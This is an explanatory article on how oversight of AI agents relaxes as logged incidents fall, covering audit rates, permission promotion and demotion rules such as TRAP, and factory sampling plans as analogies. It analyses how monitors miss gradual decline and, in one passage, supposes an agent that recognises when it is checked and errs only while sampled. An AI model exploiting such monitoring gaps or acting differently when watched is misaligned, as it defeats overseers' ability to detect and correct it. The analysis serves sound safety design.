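# Oversight that relaxes automatically when observed AI incidents are rare

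## How oversight comes to depend on the incident record

Many organisations that use AI agents base how closely they supervise them on the agents' recent behaviour. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. When an agent has gone a long time without trouble, the organisation inspects it less often, monitors it less closely, or lets it do more without asking. After something goes wrong, the organisation tightens supervision again. Sometimes people follow a formal rule in making these changes, but often they just start checking less carefully without anyone having decided that they should.

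The idea is now close to standard advice. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which notes that humans cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of work. It therefore recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". It also acknowledges that governance has not caught up with agents that gain autonomy this way.

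### The loop

Suppose a company lets an agent answer billing questions and issue refunds, and the agent acts perhaps ten thousand times a week. A person or a second program checks some of those actions and logs any problems. The share of actions checked is the audit rate. An incident is an event in which the AI system causes harm or breaks an important rule. Whoever keeps the log decides what qualifies. A refund to the wrong customer surely does, but a curt reply may not. A rule based on the log, such as "no more than two incidents in four weeks", then determines how much the company will check next month, or what the agent may do on its own.

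The agent then resumes work under reduced checking, which produces the next entries in the incident log. The rule has therefore changed how much evidence will be available the next time it is applied.

Some schemes avoid this dependence by ignoring past incidents. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in businesses, describes one in which each piece of the agent's finished work comes with a score, and anything below a fixed threshold goes to a human. In the paper, the scheme's overall reliability is the success rate of the unreviewed work plus the success rate of the human-review path, each weighted by its share of the work. A month without incidents doesn't change the threshold. But oversight depends on the incident record again as soon as a manager lowers the threshold because there has been no trouble for a while.

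### What can relax

A rule can relax three different things, and discussions of "less oversight" often run them together.

The audit rate is the easiest to measure. In the summer of 2026, Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents on the code-hosting service GitHub, found that 45.5% of merged pull requests (finished code changes) from agents had a human reviewer. The sample was only 268 changes, all from the more established projects.

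Monitoring can also become less thorough while the audit rate stays the same. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. In the survey, 73.9% said they went through an agent's changes by hand, 67.0% looked at its reasoning or its logs, and 39.1% used another tool or agent to check the work. A reviewer who used to do all three and now only skims the changes still reviews every change, but with less scrutiny.

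An agent's permission level determines what it may do without approval. Raising the level is called a promotion, and lowering it is called a demotion. At the lowest level, the refund agent drafts a refund and waits for a clerk to approve it. One level up, it pays small refunds by itself.

### Written rules and habits

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a written rule that ties oversight to the record of blocked actions. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its paid plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier (a second model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) reviews each action in place of the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rule can only tighten oversight, but other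 rules can also loosen it. PagerDuty, a software company, describes on its engineering blog a system that approves code changes automatically. The company started with projects that already had good tests and gradual rollouts, and it adjusts the degree of automation as data on sessions and rework come in. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes promoting an agent skill by skill as its rate of human corrections falls, but concedes that the rate can also be low because a reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

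Oversight can also relax through habit, without any policy requiring it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by a user's 750th session the figure passes 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, though it adds that some users may be changing a default they never liked. Human reviewers of agent-written code also tend to approve more over time. Among those whose approval rate moved by at least five percentage points, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found 65% approving more and 35% approving less. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which is probably an underestimate, since few people like to admit it.

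Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt the agent more often than new users do, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still watching and have only changed their method. That is plausible up to a point, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who interrupt for these reasons may still miss a harmful command when the work seems to be going well.

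The difference between rule and habit matters because people can look up, dispute and change the threshold in a written rule, whereas a habit has no threshold and nobody records when a reviewer begins to skim. Habit can also make a written rule ineffective. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that where human approvals are a formality, the agent's actual level of autonomy is higher than the level set in the policy.

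Software also turns habits into rules. By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on shell commands, which can do nearly anything on a computer. A user who clicks "don't ask again" once out of fatigue has given a standing permission, which is why Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

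### Why people want it

Relaxing oversight is tempting because checking takes time. One developer complained to Salerno and colleagues that constant requests cancel out the time an agent is supposed to save, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic reports that users of auto mode in its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. This gives a rough idea of how much the prompts had slowed work, although the teams that adopted auto mode early may already have been faster.

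Human attention limits oversight sooner than money does. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that too many approval requests, or rushed ones, can lower the quality of review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agent design erodes the skills overseers need. Yet people can still push back when the question seems worth it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans.

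In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions by agents, such as running a program or sending an email), Anthropic judged that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If every action were checked equally, about 992 of every thousand checks would therefore go to actions that could be undone. The estimate is limited because it comes from one company's traffic and a model did the classifying, and a reversible action can still do damage before anyone reverses it. Even so, nobody designing a system of checks from scratch would spread them evenly. Current practice may even put more oversight where it is needed less, since in the same data humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

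Relaxing oversight can also be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is the pattern one would hope to see if the agent had earned more autonomy. However, task success does not imply an absence of incidents, because an agent can complete a task and still break a rule along the way.

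### What the observed rate measures

Everything so far depends on a log, and a log contains only what somebody noticed. When Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of its models misusing websites and working around restrictions, it is careful to speak of the cases "identified to date". The true incident rate counts incidents per action whether or not anyone notices them. The observed incident rate counts only those that reach the record. To reach it, an incident has to fall among the actions that somebody checks, and the check has to recognise it. The chance of the second is the detection probability. So:

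observed incident rate = true incident rate × audit rate × detection probability

The identity holds when the checker picks actions at random, raises no false alarms and is the only source of entries in the log. If the checker targets risky actions, the relevant audit rate is the share of incidents it checks, which may be well above the share of all actions it checks. Customer complaints add entries that don't come from the checker.

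In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 100,000 actions a month and 200 of them are incidents, a true rate of 0.2%. Reviewers check 20% of the actions, so they see about 40 of the incidents, and they recognise half of those. The log therefore contains 20 incidents, an observed rate of 0.02%, which is a tenth of the true rate.

The next month the log shows 10 incidents. Perhaps the agent has improved and caused only 100. Perhaps the reviewers were busy and checked only 10% of the actions, or they checked as many as before but were tired and recognised only a quarter of the incidents they saw. With counts this small, the change may also be luck. A rule based only on the logged count will respond the same way in every case, although only a better agent is a reason to check less.

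The problem gets worse if each cut in audits lowers the count used to set the next audit rate. Suppose the company halves the audit rate whenever the monthly count of logged incidents halves. A busy manager cuts the rate from 20% to 10%, and the count drops from 20 to 10. That drop triggers a cut to 5%, the count falls to 5, and the rate halves again. Within a few months the log is nearly empty, although the agent is still causing 200 incidents a month.

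Dividing the recorded incidents by the number of checked actions, instead of by all actions, fixes part of the problem because the result no longer depends on the audit rate. For example, 20 incidents in 20,000 checks and 10 in 10,000 both give a rate of 0.1%. A clean record therefore means a run of checked actions in which no incident was observed, and unchecked actions don't count towards it. The calculated rate is still the true rate multiplied by the detection probability, and division cannot separate those two.

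Detection probability also varies widely. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89% of the same ones, so two companies running identical agents could report incident rates that differ more than sixfold. OpenAI set an automated monitor to watch its internal coding agents over five months and tens of millions of runs. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported and, according to an OpenAI statement reported by IT Brief UK, also found incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The observed rate rose because monitoring had improved. Incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly a developer looks for incidents, and developers have begun to provide that information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes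 a measure of how well the company oversees its agents' actions.

The three kinds of relaxation affect different terms in the identity. Fewer audits reduce the audit rate, and lighter monitoring reduces the detection probability. A promotion can change the true incident rate by giving the agent new things to do. For example, a month of $20 refunds without an incident is weak evidence about how the agent will handle $2,000 ones. A promotion also usually removes an approval step, which was itself a check, so the company sees less of the agent just as it starts doing unfamiliar work.

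### When calm misleads

A latent fault is a defect that has not yet caused a visible incident. A flat spare tyre is one example, because it causes no trouble until someone needs it. Similarly, the refund agent might misread the policy for customers in a country from which nobody has written in yet.

Tail risk is the part of expected harm that comes from very rare, very large events. A homeowner can expect a broken window or leaking pipe every few years, and each costs a few hundred dollars to fix. The house will probably never catch fire, but a fire could destroy it. Nearly every owner, careful or careless, would go ten years without a fire, so an owner who has done so has learned very little about whether the wiring is safe.

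Oversight is procyclical when it loosens in calm periods and tightens after trouble, which makes swings in risk larger. For example, a household might stop paying for a chimney sweep because it has had no chimney fire for several winters. Soot builds up during the same winters that reassured them. After a fire, they have the chimney swept every month, when there is hardly any soot to remove. A countercyclical household would have used the quiet winters to reline the flue. The economist Hyman Minsky argued similarly that in finance, years of calm encourage the borrowing that makes the next crisis worse.

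When oversight relaxes because few incidents have been recorded, it can lose the checks that would have found a growing fault. It can also work as intended, if the agent has improved and reviewers spend the freed hours on something riskier. The incident record looks the same in both cases for a long time, so a quiet record alone doesn't show whether less checking is justified.

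## Rules that raise and lower an agent's permissions

A permission rule needs a scale of levels, a measure of the agent's behavior, and conditions for promotion and demotion. Several companies and research groups published such rules in 2026, and nearly all of them make promotion slow and demotion quick, because a late promotion usually does less harm than a late demotion. If a company is slow to promote its refund agent, clerks spend a few extra weeks approving refunds that were fine anyway, but if it is slow to demote an agent that has started making mistakes, it pays the wrong people and may not get the money back.

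The designs differ more in what triggers a demotion. An agent can get worse overnight after a faulty software update, or over months as customers start asking about products it has little information about. Some rules respond instantly to a sudden decline but never to a slow one.

### Promotion when corrections fall

*The Digital Apprentice* proposes promoting an agent skill by skill, so the refund agent might answer billing questions alone while a clerk still approves its refunds. There are four levels. At the first, the agent only watches people work. At the second, it writes drafts in a sandbox (an isolated test area), and a supervisor reviews all of them. At the third, it produces work for real use, but a person approves the work before it has any outside effect. At the fourth, it works alone, and people step in only for exceptions.

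An agent moves from watching to drafting as soon as a person allows it. To rise further, it has to meet conditions that the paper writes out as a formula. The system groups the agent's outputs into windows of equal size and calculates the share in each window that a person had to correct. The agent moves up if:

- the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier;
- the rate is also at or below a fixed limit;
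- enough of the outputs pass an automatic quality score, where the company has a validated one;
- a person signs off on the promotion.

Suppose each window holds 100 refunds and the limit is 5%. A clerk corrects 20 refunds in the first window, then 14, 9 and 4. The latest rate of 4% is below both the limit and the 20% of three windows ago, so the agent qualifies if the quality score is good enough and a manager agrees. But taken literally, the formula blocks an agent that needed no corrections in any of the four windows, because its latest rate is not lower than its first.

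The clerk's numbers could also come from an agent that never improved. If 20 refunds in every 100 were wrong all along, a clerk whose attention was fading might catch all 20 at first, then 14, 9 and 4. Requiring a falling rate makes the problem worse, because fading attention produces a falling rate by itself. The quality score could expose this, but companies without a validated score skip that condition. The paper warns of careless reviewing and recommends guarding against it with periodic seeded tests, which plant harmless faults to measure whether the checks catch them.

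The system automatically moves a skill down when the correction rate exceeds a limit, or when incoming work is too unlike what the agent has handled before. The agent then has to meet all the conditions again, including a new sign-off. At the top level, the correction rate is weak evidence because people correct only exceptions, so the rate can stay low even while the work gets worse.

A single average can also be a poor trigger for changing permissions, because it can hide a drop in one measure. When the researchers switched the agent to an unfamiliar topic in the paper's pilot, the average of six quality measures fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear, realistic next step fell to 0.770. The framework therefore tracks each measure separately. The pilot used only 40 to 60 prompts per comparison and a second model as the judge, and it didn't test the promotion rule.

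### How TRAP works

The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP) changes an agent's level without a human signature. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, give its rules in enough detail to follow by hand. At regular intervals, TRAP combines three numbers between 0 and 1 into a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

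The three numbers estimate how trustworthy the agent is, how steadily it is operating and how risky its current situation is. Some other monitoring system has to supply them. An agent with trust of 0.8, stability of 0.8 and risk of 0.2 has a readiness of 0.60. Five cut-offs, at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, divide the scale into six levels from 0 to 5, so a readiness of 0.60 maps to level 3. The paper leaves each company to decide what each level permits. For example, level 1 might let the refund agent draft refunds, and level 4 might let it pay up to $500 on its own.

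The agent starts at the level its readiness maps to. After each new reading, TRAP applies these steps in order:

1. If readiness has dropped by more than 0.10 since the last reading, the agent falls immediately to the level the new reading maps to, or stays where it is if it is already lower. Any progress towards promotion is lost.
2. Otherwise, if readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, the reading counts towards promotion. Three such readings in a row raise the agent one level.
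3. Otherwise the level stays the same and the count goes back to zero.

An agent at level 3 therefore needs three consecutive readiness readings of 0.70 or more to reach level 4. If its readiness then falls from 0.72 to 0.40 in one step, the agent drops two levels at once. Regaining those levels takes six good readings, even if readiness recovers immediately. No agent can earn promotion to level 5, because that requires a readiness of 0.85 and the formula's maximum is 0.80.

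These steps lower an agent's level only when its readiness drops sharply. If readiness falls from 0.70 to 0.20 in drops of 0.05, no single drop exceeds 0.10, so the agent stays at level 4 even though its readiness now maps to level 1.

The table compares this with a symmetric rule that Shihab and colleagues also tested, which demotes an agent as slowly as it promotes one. The symmetric rule lowers the agent one level after three readings in a row more than 0.05 below the bottom of its current level.

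| Interval | Readiness | Level it maps to | Level under TRAP | Level under the symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

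The symmetric rule stays one level behind for most of the decline and catches up soon after readiness stops falling. TRAP doesn't catch up while readiness stays at 0.20, so the refund agent can keep paying out up to $500 at a time even though its readings would justify only drafts.

With a more sensitive trigger of 0.04 instead of 0.10, the slide in the table would cause a demotion, but a slide in steps of 0.03 still wouldn't. Ordinary noise would also start to demote agents that were working normally. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger for low readiness but haven't tested it.

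The readiness score can fall gradually even when an agent fails suddenly. Suppose a company defines trust as the share of the agent's last 50 actions that went well, and updates it after every action. If the agent suddenly starts getting everything wrong, trust falls by at most 0.02 per action and readiness by 0.01, a tenth of the drop needed to trigger a demotion. The agent therefore keeps its level unless stability or risk changes sharply at the same time.

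### Sudden and gradual decline in simulation

Shihab and colleagues tested five rules on the same 100 simulated histories, so any difference in the results comes from the rules. In each history, an agent works normally for 40 intervals, does badly for 20 and recovers over the last 40. The five rules are TRAP, the symmetric rule, a static rule that never changes the agent's level, and two versions of TRAP, one that uses only trust and one that uses only risk.

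When the agent got worse all at once, TRAP demoted it in the same interval in every history, while the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. Once conditions improved, TRAP promoted the agent again after 10.7 intervals on average, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. This difference probably overstates TRAP's advantage, because the researchers timed the first promotion from whatever level the agent had fallen to, and an agent that has fallen further needs a lower score for its first promotion. In 65 of the 99 histories where both rules promoted the agent again, they did so at the same time.

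The researchers then spread the same deterioration over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. The next table gives the average number of the 20 bad intervals that the agent spent at a higher level than its readiness supported.

| Rule | Sudden decline | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 intervals | Over 20 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 19.9 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 15.4 |
| Symmetric | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TRAP | 0.8 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 15.9 |

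Under gradual decline, TRAP did about as badly as the static rule, which never changes the agent's level. It demoted the agent in only 4 of the 100 histories when the decline took 5 intervals, and in none when it took longer. With the two slower declines, it did slightly worse than the static rule because it had promoted the agent in five histories before the decline began. TRAP's figure improves as the decline gets slower only because readiness then takes longer to fall below the agent's level.

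The symmetric rule also did poorly, leaving the agent's level too high about half the time. But the measure counts intervals, so being one level too high counts the same as being three too high. In the worked example above, both rules leave the agent's level too high from interval 2 to interval 10, but the symmetric rule is never off by more than one level.

An operator could easily miss TRAP's failure. Shihab and colleagues also scored each rule on stability, the share of intervals in which the agent's level didn't change. Under gradual decline, TRAP scored above 99%, which would normally look like a good result.

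Shihab and colleagues have not run TRAP on a real agent. The exact averages depend on how they generated their data, but the failure under slow decline follows from the rule itself. Their simulation also relies on the readiness score being correct. In practice, the trust estimate may come from an incident record, which can improve just because reviewers are catching fewer incidents.

### Same readings, different permissions

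TRAP is path dependent, which means an agent's level depends on both its current readiness and its earlier readiness. Two agents can both have a steady readiness of 0.54, which maps to level 3, and be at different levels. If one started at 0.70, at level 4, and declined gradually, it is still at level 4. If the other started at 0.30, at level 1, and improved, it is held at level 2 because promotion to level 3 requires readings of at least 0.55. The declining agent is therefore allowed to do more than the improving one for as long as their readings stay the same.

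A little path dependence is useful. A thermostat might switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't switch every few seconds. At 20 degrees, the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling. But under TRAP, an agent can end up several levels away from what its readiness supports. In an earlier study that Shihab and colleagues summarise, researchers built histories that ended on identical readings but were designed to bring out differences in the final level. Those levels were three apart in all 50 conditions they tried. In ordinary simulated runs, around half of the conditions that recurred appeared at two or more levels, although part of this comes from agents keeping their level from one interval to the next.

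A manager therefore can't tell from an agent's level how well it is doing now. An agent at level 4 may be reliable, or it may have been reliable last spring and gradually declined since. If the company also audits high-level agents less, an agent that has declined will be audited less than it should be.

Sato (2026) proposed limiting the influence of an agent's old successes by moving its scores gradually back towards a neutral starting value while it is inactive. The proposal, *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Operators may automate reductions in an agent's authority, but only a person can approve an increase. Because the score adjustment applies only to inactive agents, a slow decline in a busy agent would still have to be detected from its measured performance.

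### Other ways to trigger a demotion

Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* recommends a rule that would respond to the slow slide in the first table. It describes the company's own product and gives no results from using it. An agent receives a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions, and the score places it in one of four tiers. The top tier covers scores from 91 to 100. An agent needs a score of about 96 throughout the window to enter that tier, and loses it when the score falls to the bottom of the range, however slowly. Fifty actions is a short record, though, because the refund agent takes ten thousand actions a week and gets through fifty in under an hour.

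The score is a weighted average in which safety counts for 20%. An agent with a safety score of 60 and perfect marks for everything else would average 92 and stay in the top tier. To prevent this, AWS sets a separate minimum for safety and demotes an agent as soon as its safety score falls below it. Operators' rejections also cap the safety score, so an agent that has 30% of its proposed actions rejected can't score above 70. An operator who approves everything without reading it doesn't limit the score.

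Averages can also hide problems in one type of work. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. The system has automatic cutoffs called circuit breakers. If too many repairs of one kind fail within a set time, the agent drops to a lower permission level for that kind only. If failures jump across all kinds, the whole system can go back to suggesting repairs for people to carry out.

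Suppose the agents handle 1,000 faults a week and fail on 10 of the 20 that involve firewalls. If they fix everything else, their overall failure rate is only 1%, but their failure rate on firewall faults is 50%. A separate breaker for firewall repairs would catch this. But if a type of fault comes up only twice a month, enough failures to trip its breaker could take a long time to accumulate.

The network agents earn promotion by performing well for a minimum period on several measures, including how often people override them. At the highest level they may revise their own procedures, and after a revision their past record is based on procedures they no longer use. Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood faults by themselves. He doesn't give the thresholds for promotion or demotion, so it is hard to judge how the system would handle a slow decline in performance.

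Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic presents this as a fallback for when the agent can't make progress. It also works as a demotion rule, and because it counts blocked attempts, it can act before any harm occurs, without anyone having to notice an incident. But it counts only the actions that the classifier recognises as dangerous, and an agent with nineteen blocks in a session, no three in a row, keeps its permissions.

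The fallback also leaves decisions to people, who stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did in Anthropic's experiment. A user who has just seen three blocks in a row is probably more alert than those testers were, but the alertness may not last. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

### How common these permissions are

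Many organisations already let agents act without human review, or plan to. The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people whose organisations use autonomous agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 75% said they let some changes to live systems go ahead based on automated tests alone, or were building towards this within a year. In August the share was 56%, made up of 32% who already allowed it for specific low-risk agents or changes and 24% who were still building towards it.

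The two samples are not strictly comparable, because they were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. There were 108 respondents in July, according to a consultancy's summary (Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake*, 2026), and 140 in August. People with the final say on buying AI made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. This difference doesn't explain the fall, because these buyers were more favourable to unreviewed changes than the average respondent in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among the buyers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

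An earlier survey also makes it less likely that July was just an odd month. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) put the June figure at 66% of all 157 respondents, compared with 47% of all respondents in August. Readers of one website are still not a random sample of companies, and Plumb notes that the data don't show why respondents became more cautious. Bad experiences are one possible reason. Among August respondents whose organisations test their AI before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw.

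These surveys covered whether agents' changes go ahead without review, but not how an agent qualifies to make them. A company that lets agents skip review only after a long record would give the same answer as one that switched off review for all of them.

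## Rules that set how much is audited

An audit rule sets what share of an agent's actions someone checks and when that share changes. Factories used such rules long before AI agents existed, because inspecting every item cost too much and inspecting none let bad ones through. Companies now use similar rules for agents, reducing inspection after a run of good results and increasing it again after a bad one. Factory statisticians also calculated how many defects get past such a rule, though the answer depends heavily on what they assume about the production line.

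### Dodge's sampling plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for goods that come off a line one at a time. It goes by the name CSP-1, for "continuous sampling plan", and has two steps, which Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes as follows:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items. As soon as one of them is defective, go back to step 1.

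Suppose i is 100, f is 1/10, 2% of the items are defective, and the inspector replaces every defective item she finds with a good one. On average, she inspects 327 items before she sees 100 good ones in a row. She then inspects only one item in ten, so on average another 500 items pass, 50 of them inspected, before she finds a defect. Defects can reach customers only among the 450 items she didn't inspect, and 2% of 450 is 9. Customers therefore receive an average of 9 defects per full cycle of 827 items, or about 1.1%.

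For any constant defect rate p, with q = 1 − p, the formula is:

outgoing defect rate = p(1 − f)qⁱ / (f + (1 − f)qⁱ)

The table gives some results for i = 100 and f = 1/10.

| Defect rate on the line | Share of items inspected | Outgoing defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.42% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 3% | 70% | 0.90% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 0.002% |

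The outgoing defect rate peaks at about 1.1%, when the line's defect rate is just over 2%. If the line gets worse than that, the outgoing rate falls, because the inspector keeps finding defects and rarely leaves step 1. The factory can therefore promise customers an average of no more than 1.1% defects without knowing how good its line is.

The promise also holds only if the inspector recognises every defect she looks at. If she recognises only half, she sees 5% defects on a line that has 10%. She inspects 95% of the items, as in the table, but misses half the defects among them, and 5.3% of the delivered items are defective. Reviewers who missed as many dangerous commands as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did would let most of the problems through even if they inspected everything.

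### When the defect rate changes with the inspection

Dodge assumed that the production line was in "statistical control". *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines this as every item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that CSP-1 still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but the limit is different.

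The worst case is a line that makes only good items while the inspector checks everything, and only bad ones while she samples. She sees 100 good items and starts sampling one item in 10. On average, the tenth bad item is the first she inspects. She replaces it and returns to full inspection, but nine bad items have already gone out, so 9 of the 110 items are defective, or about 8.2%. In general, if she starts sampling after i good items and inspects one in k, the limit on the defect rate is (k − 1)/(k + i).

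In this worst case, the inspector checks 101 of every 110 items and finds one defect, so the defect rate in her records is about 1%. If she assumed the rate was constant, she would calculate from the formula that about 0.76% of the delivered items were defective, less than a tenth of the true figure. She could discover the problem by counting defects separately for the two steps, since she would find none under full inspection, while every item she sampled would be defective.

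Critics regard the 8.2% figure as unrealistic. According to Hryniewicz, White showed in 1965 that it describes a line run by an all-knowing "evil demon" who tries to outwit the inspector. In 1964, Hillier had proposed a milder test, in which the defect rate jumps once and stays high. By his formula, the plan above allows an average of about 8 extra defects after the jump, however high the rate goes. A permanent failure does limited damage because the inspector soon returns to full inspection and stays there.

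But the defect rate can depend on the inspection even without a demon, and a swing much smaller than 0% to 100% can break the factory's promise. Suppose the rate is 2% during sampling and zero during full inspection. A cycle then lasts 600 items on average, and 9 defects get through. That is 1.5%, above the promised 1.1%, although the line's defect rate never exceeded 2%.

Something similar could easily happen with AI agents. If a company cuts the audit rate and gives the agent harder work on the same day, the agent makes more mistakes during sampling than under full inspection. After a single observed mistake, the company returns the agent to easier work, where it does well again. An agent that could tell when it was being checked might also produce this pattern on purpose.

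The gap between the two limits widens as the inspector samples less. The next table keeps i at 100.

| Share inspected while sampling | Limit with a constant defect rate | Limit without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| 1 in 20 | 1.5% | 15.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.6% | 49.5% |

If the defect rate is constant, sampling a tenth as many items raises the limit from 1.1% to 2.6%, which many factories might accept to save work, but if the rate varies, nearly half of what customers receive could be defective. Some plans move a factory down this table automatically. In 1955 Lieberman and Solomon published one with several sampling levels, in which the inspector samples less and less as good results continue.

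Returning to full inspection after a single defect disrupts the work, so in 1951 Dodge and Torrey published a version that returns to it only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. But Hryniewicz notes that this version protects less well against a sudden drop in quality. Dodge and Torrey added another version in which the inspector checks the next four items after finding a defect while sampling.

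### Switching rules for batches

Many factories inspect goods in batches, or "lots". An inspector takes a sample from each lot and accepts the whole lot if the sample contains few enough defects. MIL-STD-105, a US military standard, set three grades of inspection for this: normal, tightened and reduced. Tightened inspection usually keeps the sample the same size but allows fewer defects in it, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. The last edition, from 1989, has these rules for switching:

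- **Normal to tightened:** two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail.
- **Tightened to normal:** five lots in a row pass.
- **Normal to reduced:** ten lots in a row pass, their samples contain no more than a set number of defects in total, production is steady, and the authority in charge wants the change.
- **Reduced to normal:** one lot fails, production becomes irregular, or other conditions call for it.

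If five lots fail during a period of tightened inspection, the inspector stops accepting lots based on samples until the supplier has fixed the problem.

The international counterpart is ISO 2859-1, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its current edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), treats tightening as an "automatic protection" for the customer but leaves reduced inspection "at the discretion of the responsible authority". Sato's draft for AI agents makes the same distinction. The new edition also adds skip-lot inspection, a grade beyond reduced inspection in which the inspector skips some lots. Both the producer and the product must first qualify, and the inspector chooses the skipped lots at random, so the factory can't know in advance which they will be.

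The requirement for steady production matters as much as the run of good lots. *MIL-STD-1916*, another US military standard, applies it to continuous sampling like Dodge's. Sampling may start only if all the units have the same configuration and the factory makes them under stable conditions. The inspector goes back to checking every unit if a defect is found, production stops for more than three operating days, or conditions are no longer stable. Under an equivalent rule, the refund agent would return to full checking whenever its underlying model was updated, even if the agent had never made a mistake. TRAP has no such condition, so an updated agent would keep its level unless its readiness score dropped sharply.

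### Auditing more where errors are uncertain

An agent's actions vary more than bolts on a production line, and a company often has some idea of which kinds are likely to go wrong. Neyman allocation, a method from survey statistics, uses this knowledge to get the most precise estimate of the overall error rate from a fixed number of checks. It sets the audit rate for each kind of work in proportion to the standard deviation of the result. For a check that an action either passes or fails, this is √(m(1 − m)), where m is the expected error rate. The audit rate is therefore zero for work expected never to go wrong and highest for work expected to go wrong half the time, where the result is hardest to predict.

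Suppose the refund agent handles 9,000 domestic refunds and 1,000 foreign ones a week, and the company expects errors in 1% of the domestic refunds and 20% of the foreign ones. The standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.4, so the company should audit foreign refunds at four times the rate of domestic ones. If it can make 1,000 checks, it would check about 8% of domestic refunds and 31% of foreign ones. If it picked refunds at random from all 10,000, it would need about 1,680 checks to estimate the overall error rate equally well.

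The company then has to correct for the uneven checking. Its 1,000 checks would find about 69 errors, which suggests an error rate of 6.9%, but the true rate is 2.9%. To correct for this, the company counts each error as 1 divided by the probability that its refund would be checked. An error in a foreign refund then counts as about 3 errors, and one in a domestic refund as about 13. This works only if the company knows those probabilities and none of them is zero. If it never checks a certain kind of refund, it can't use weighting to estimate how many of them are wrong.

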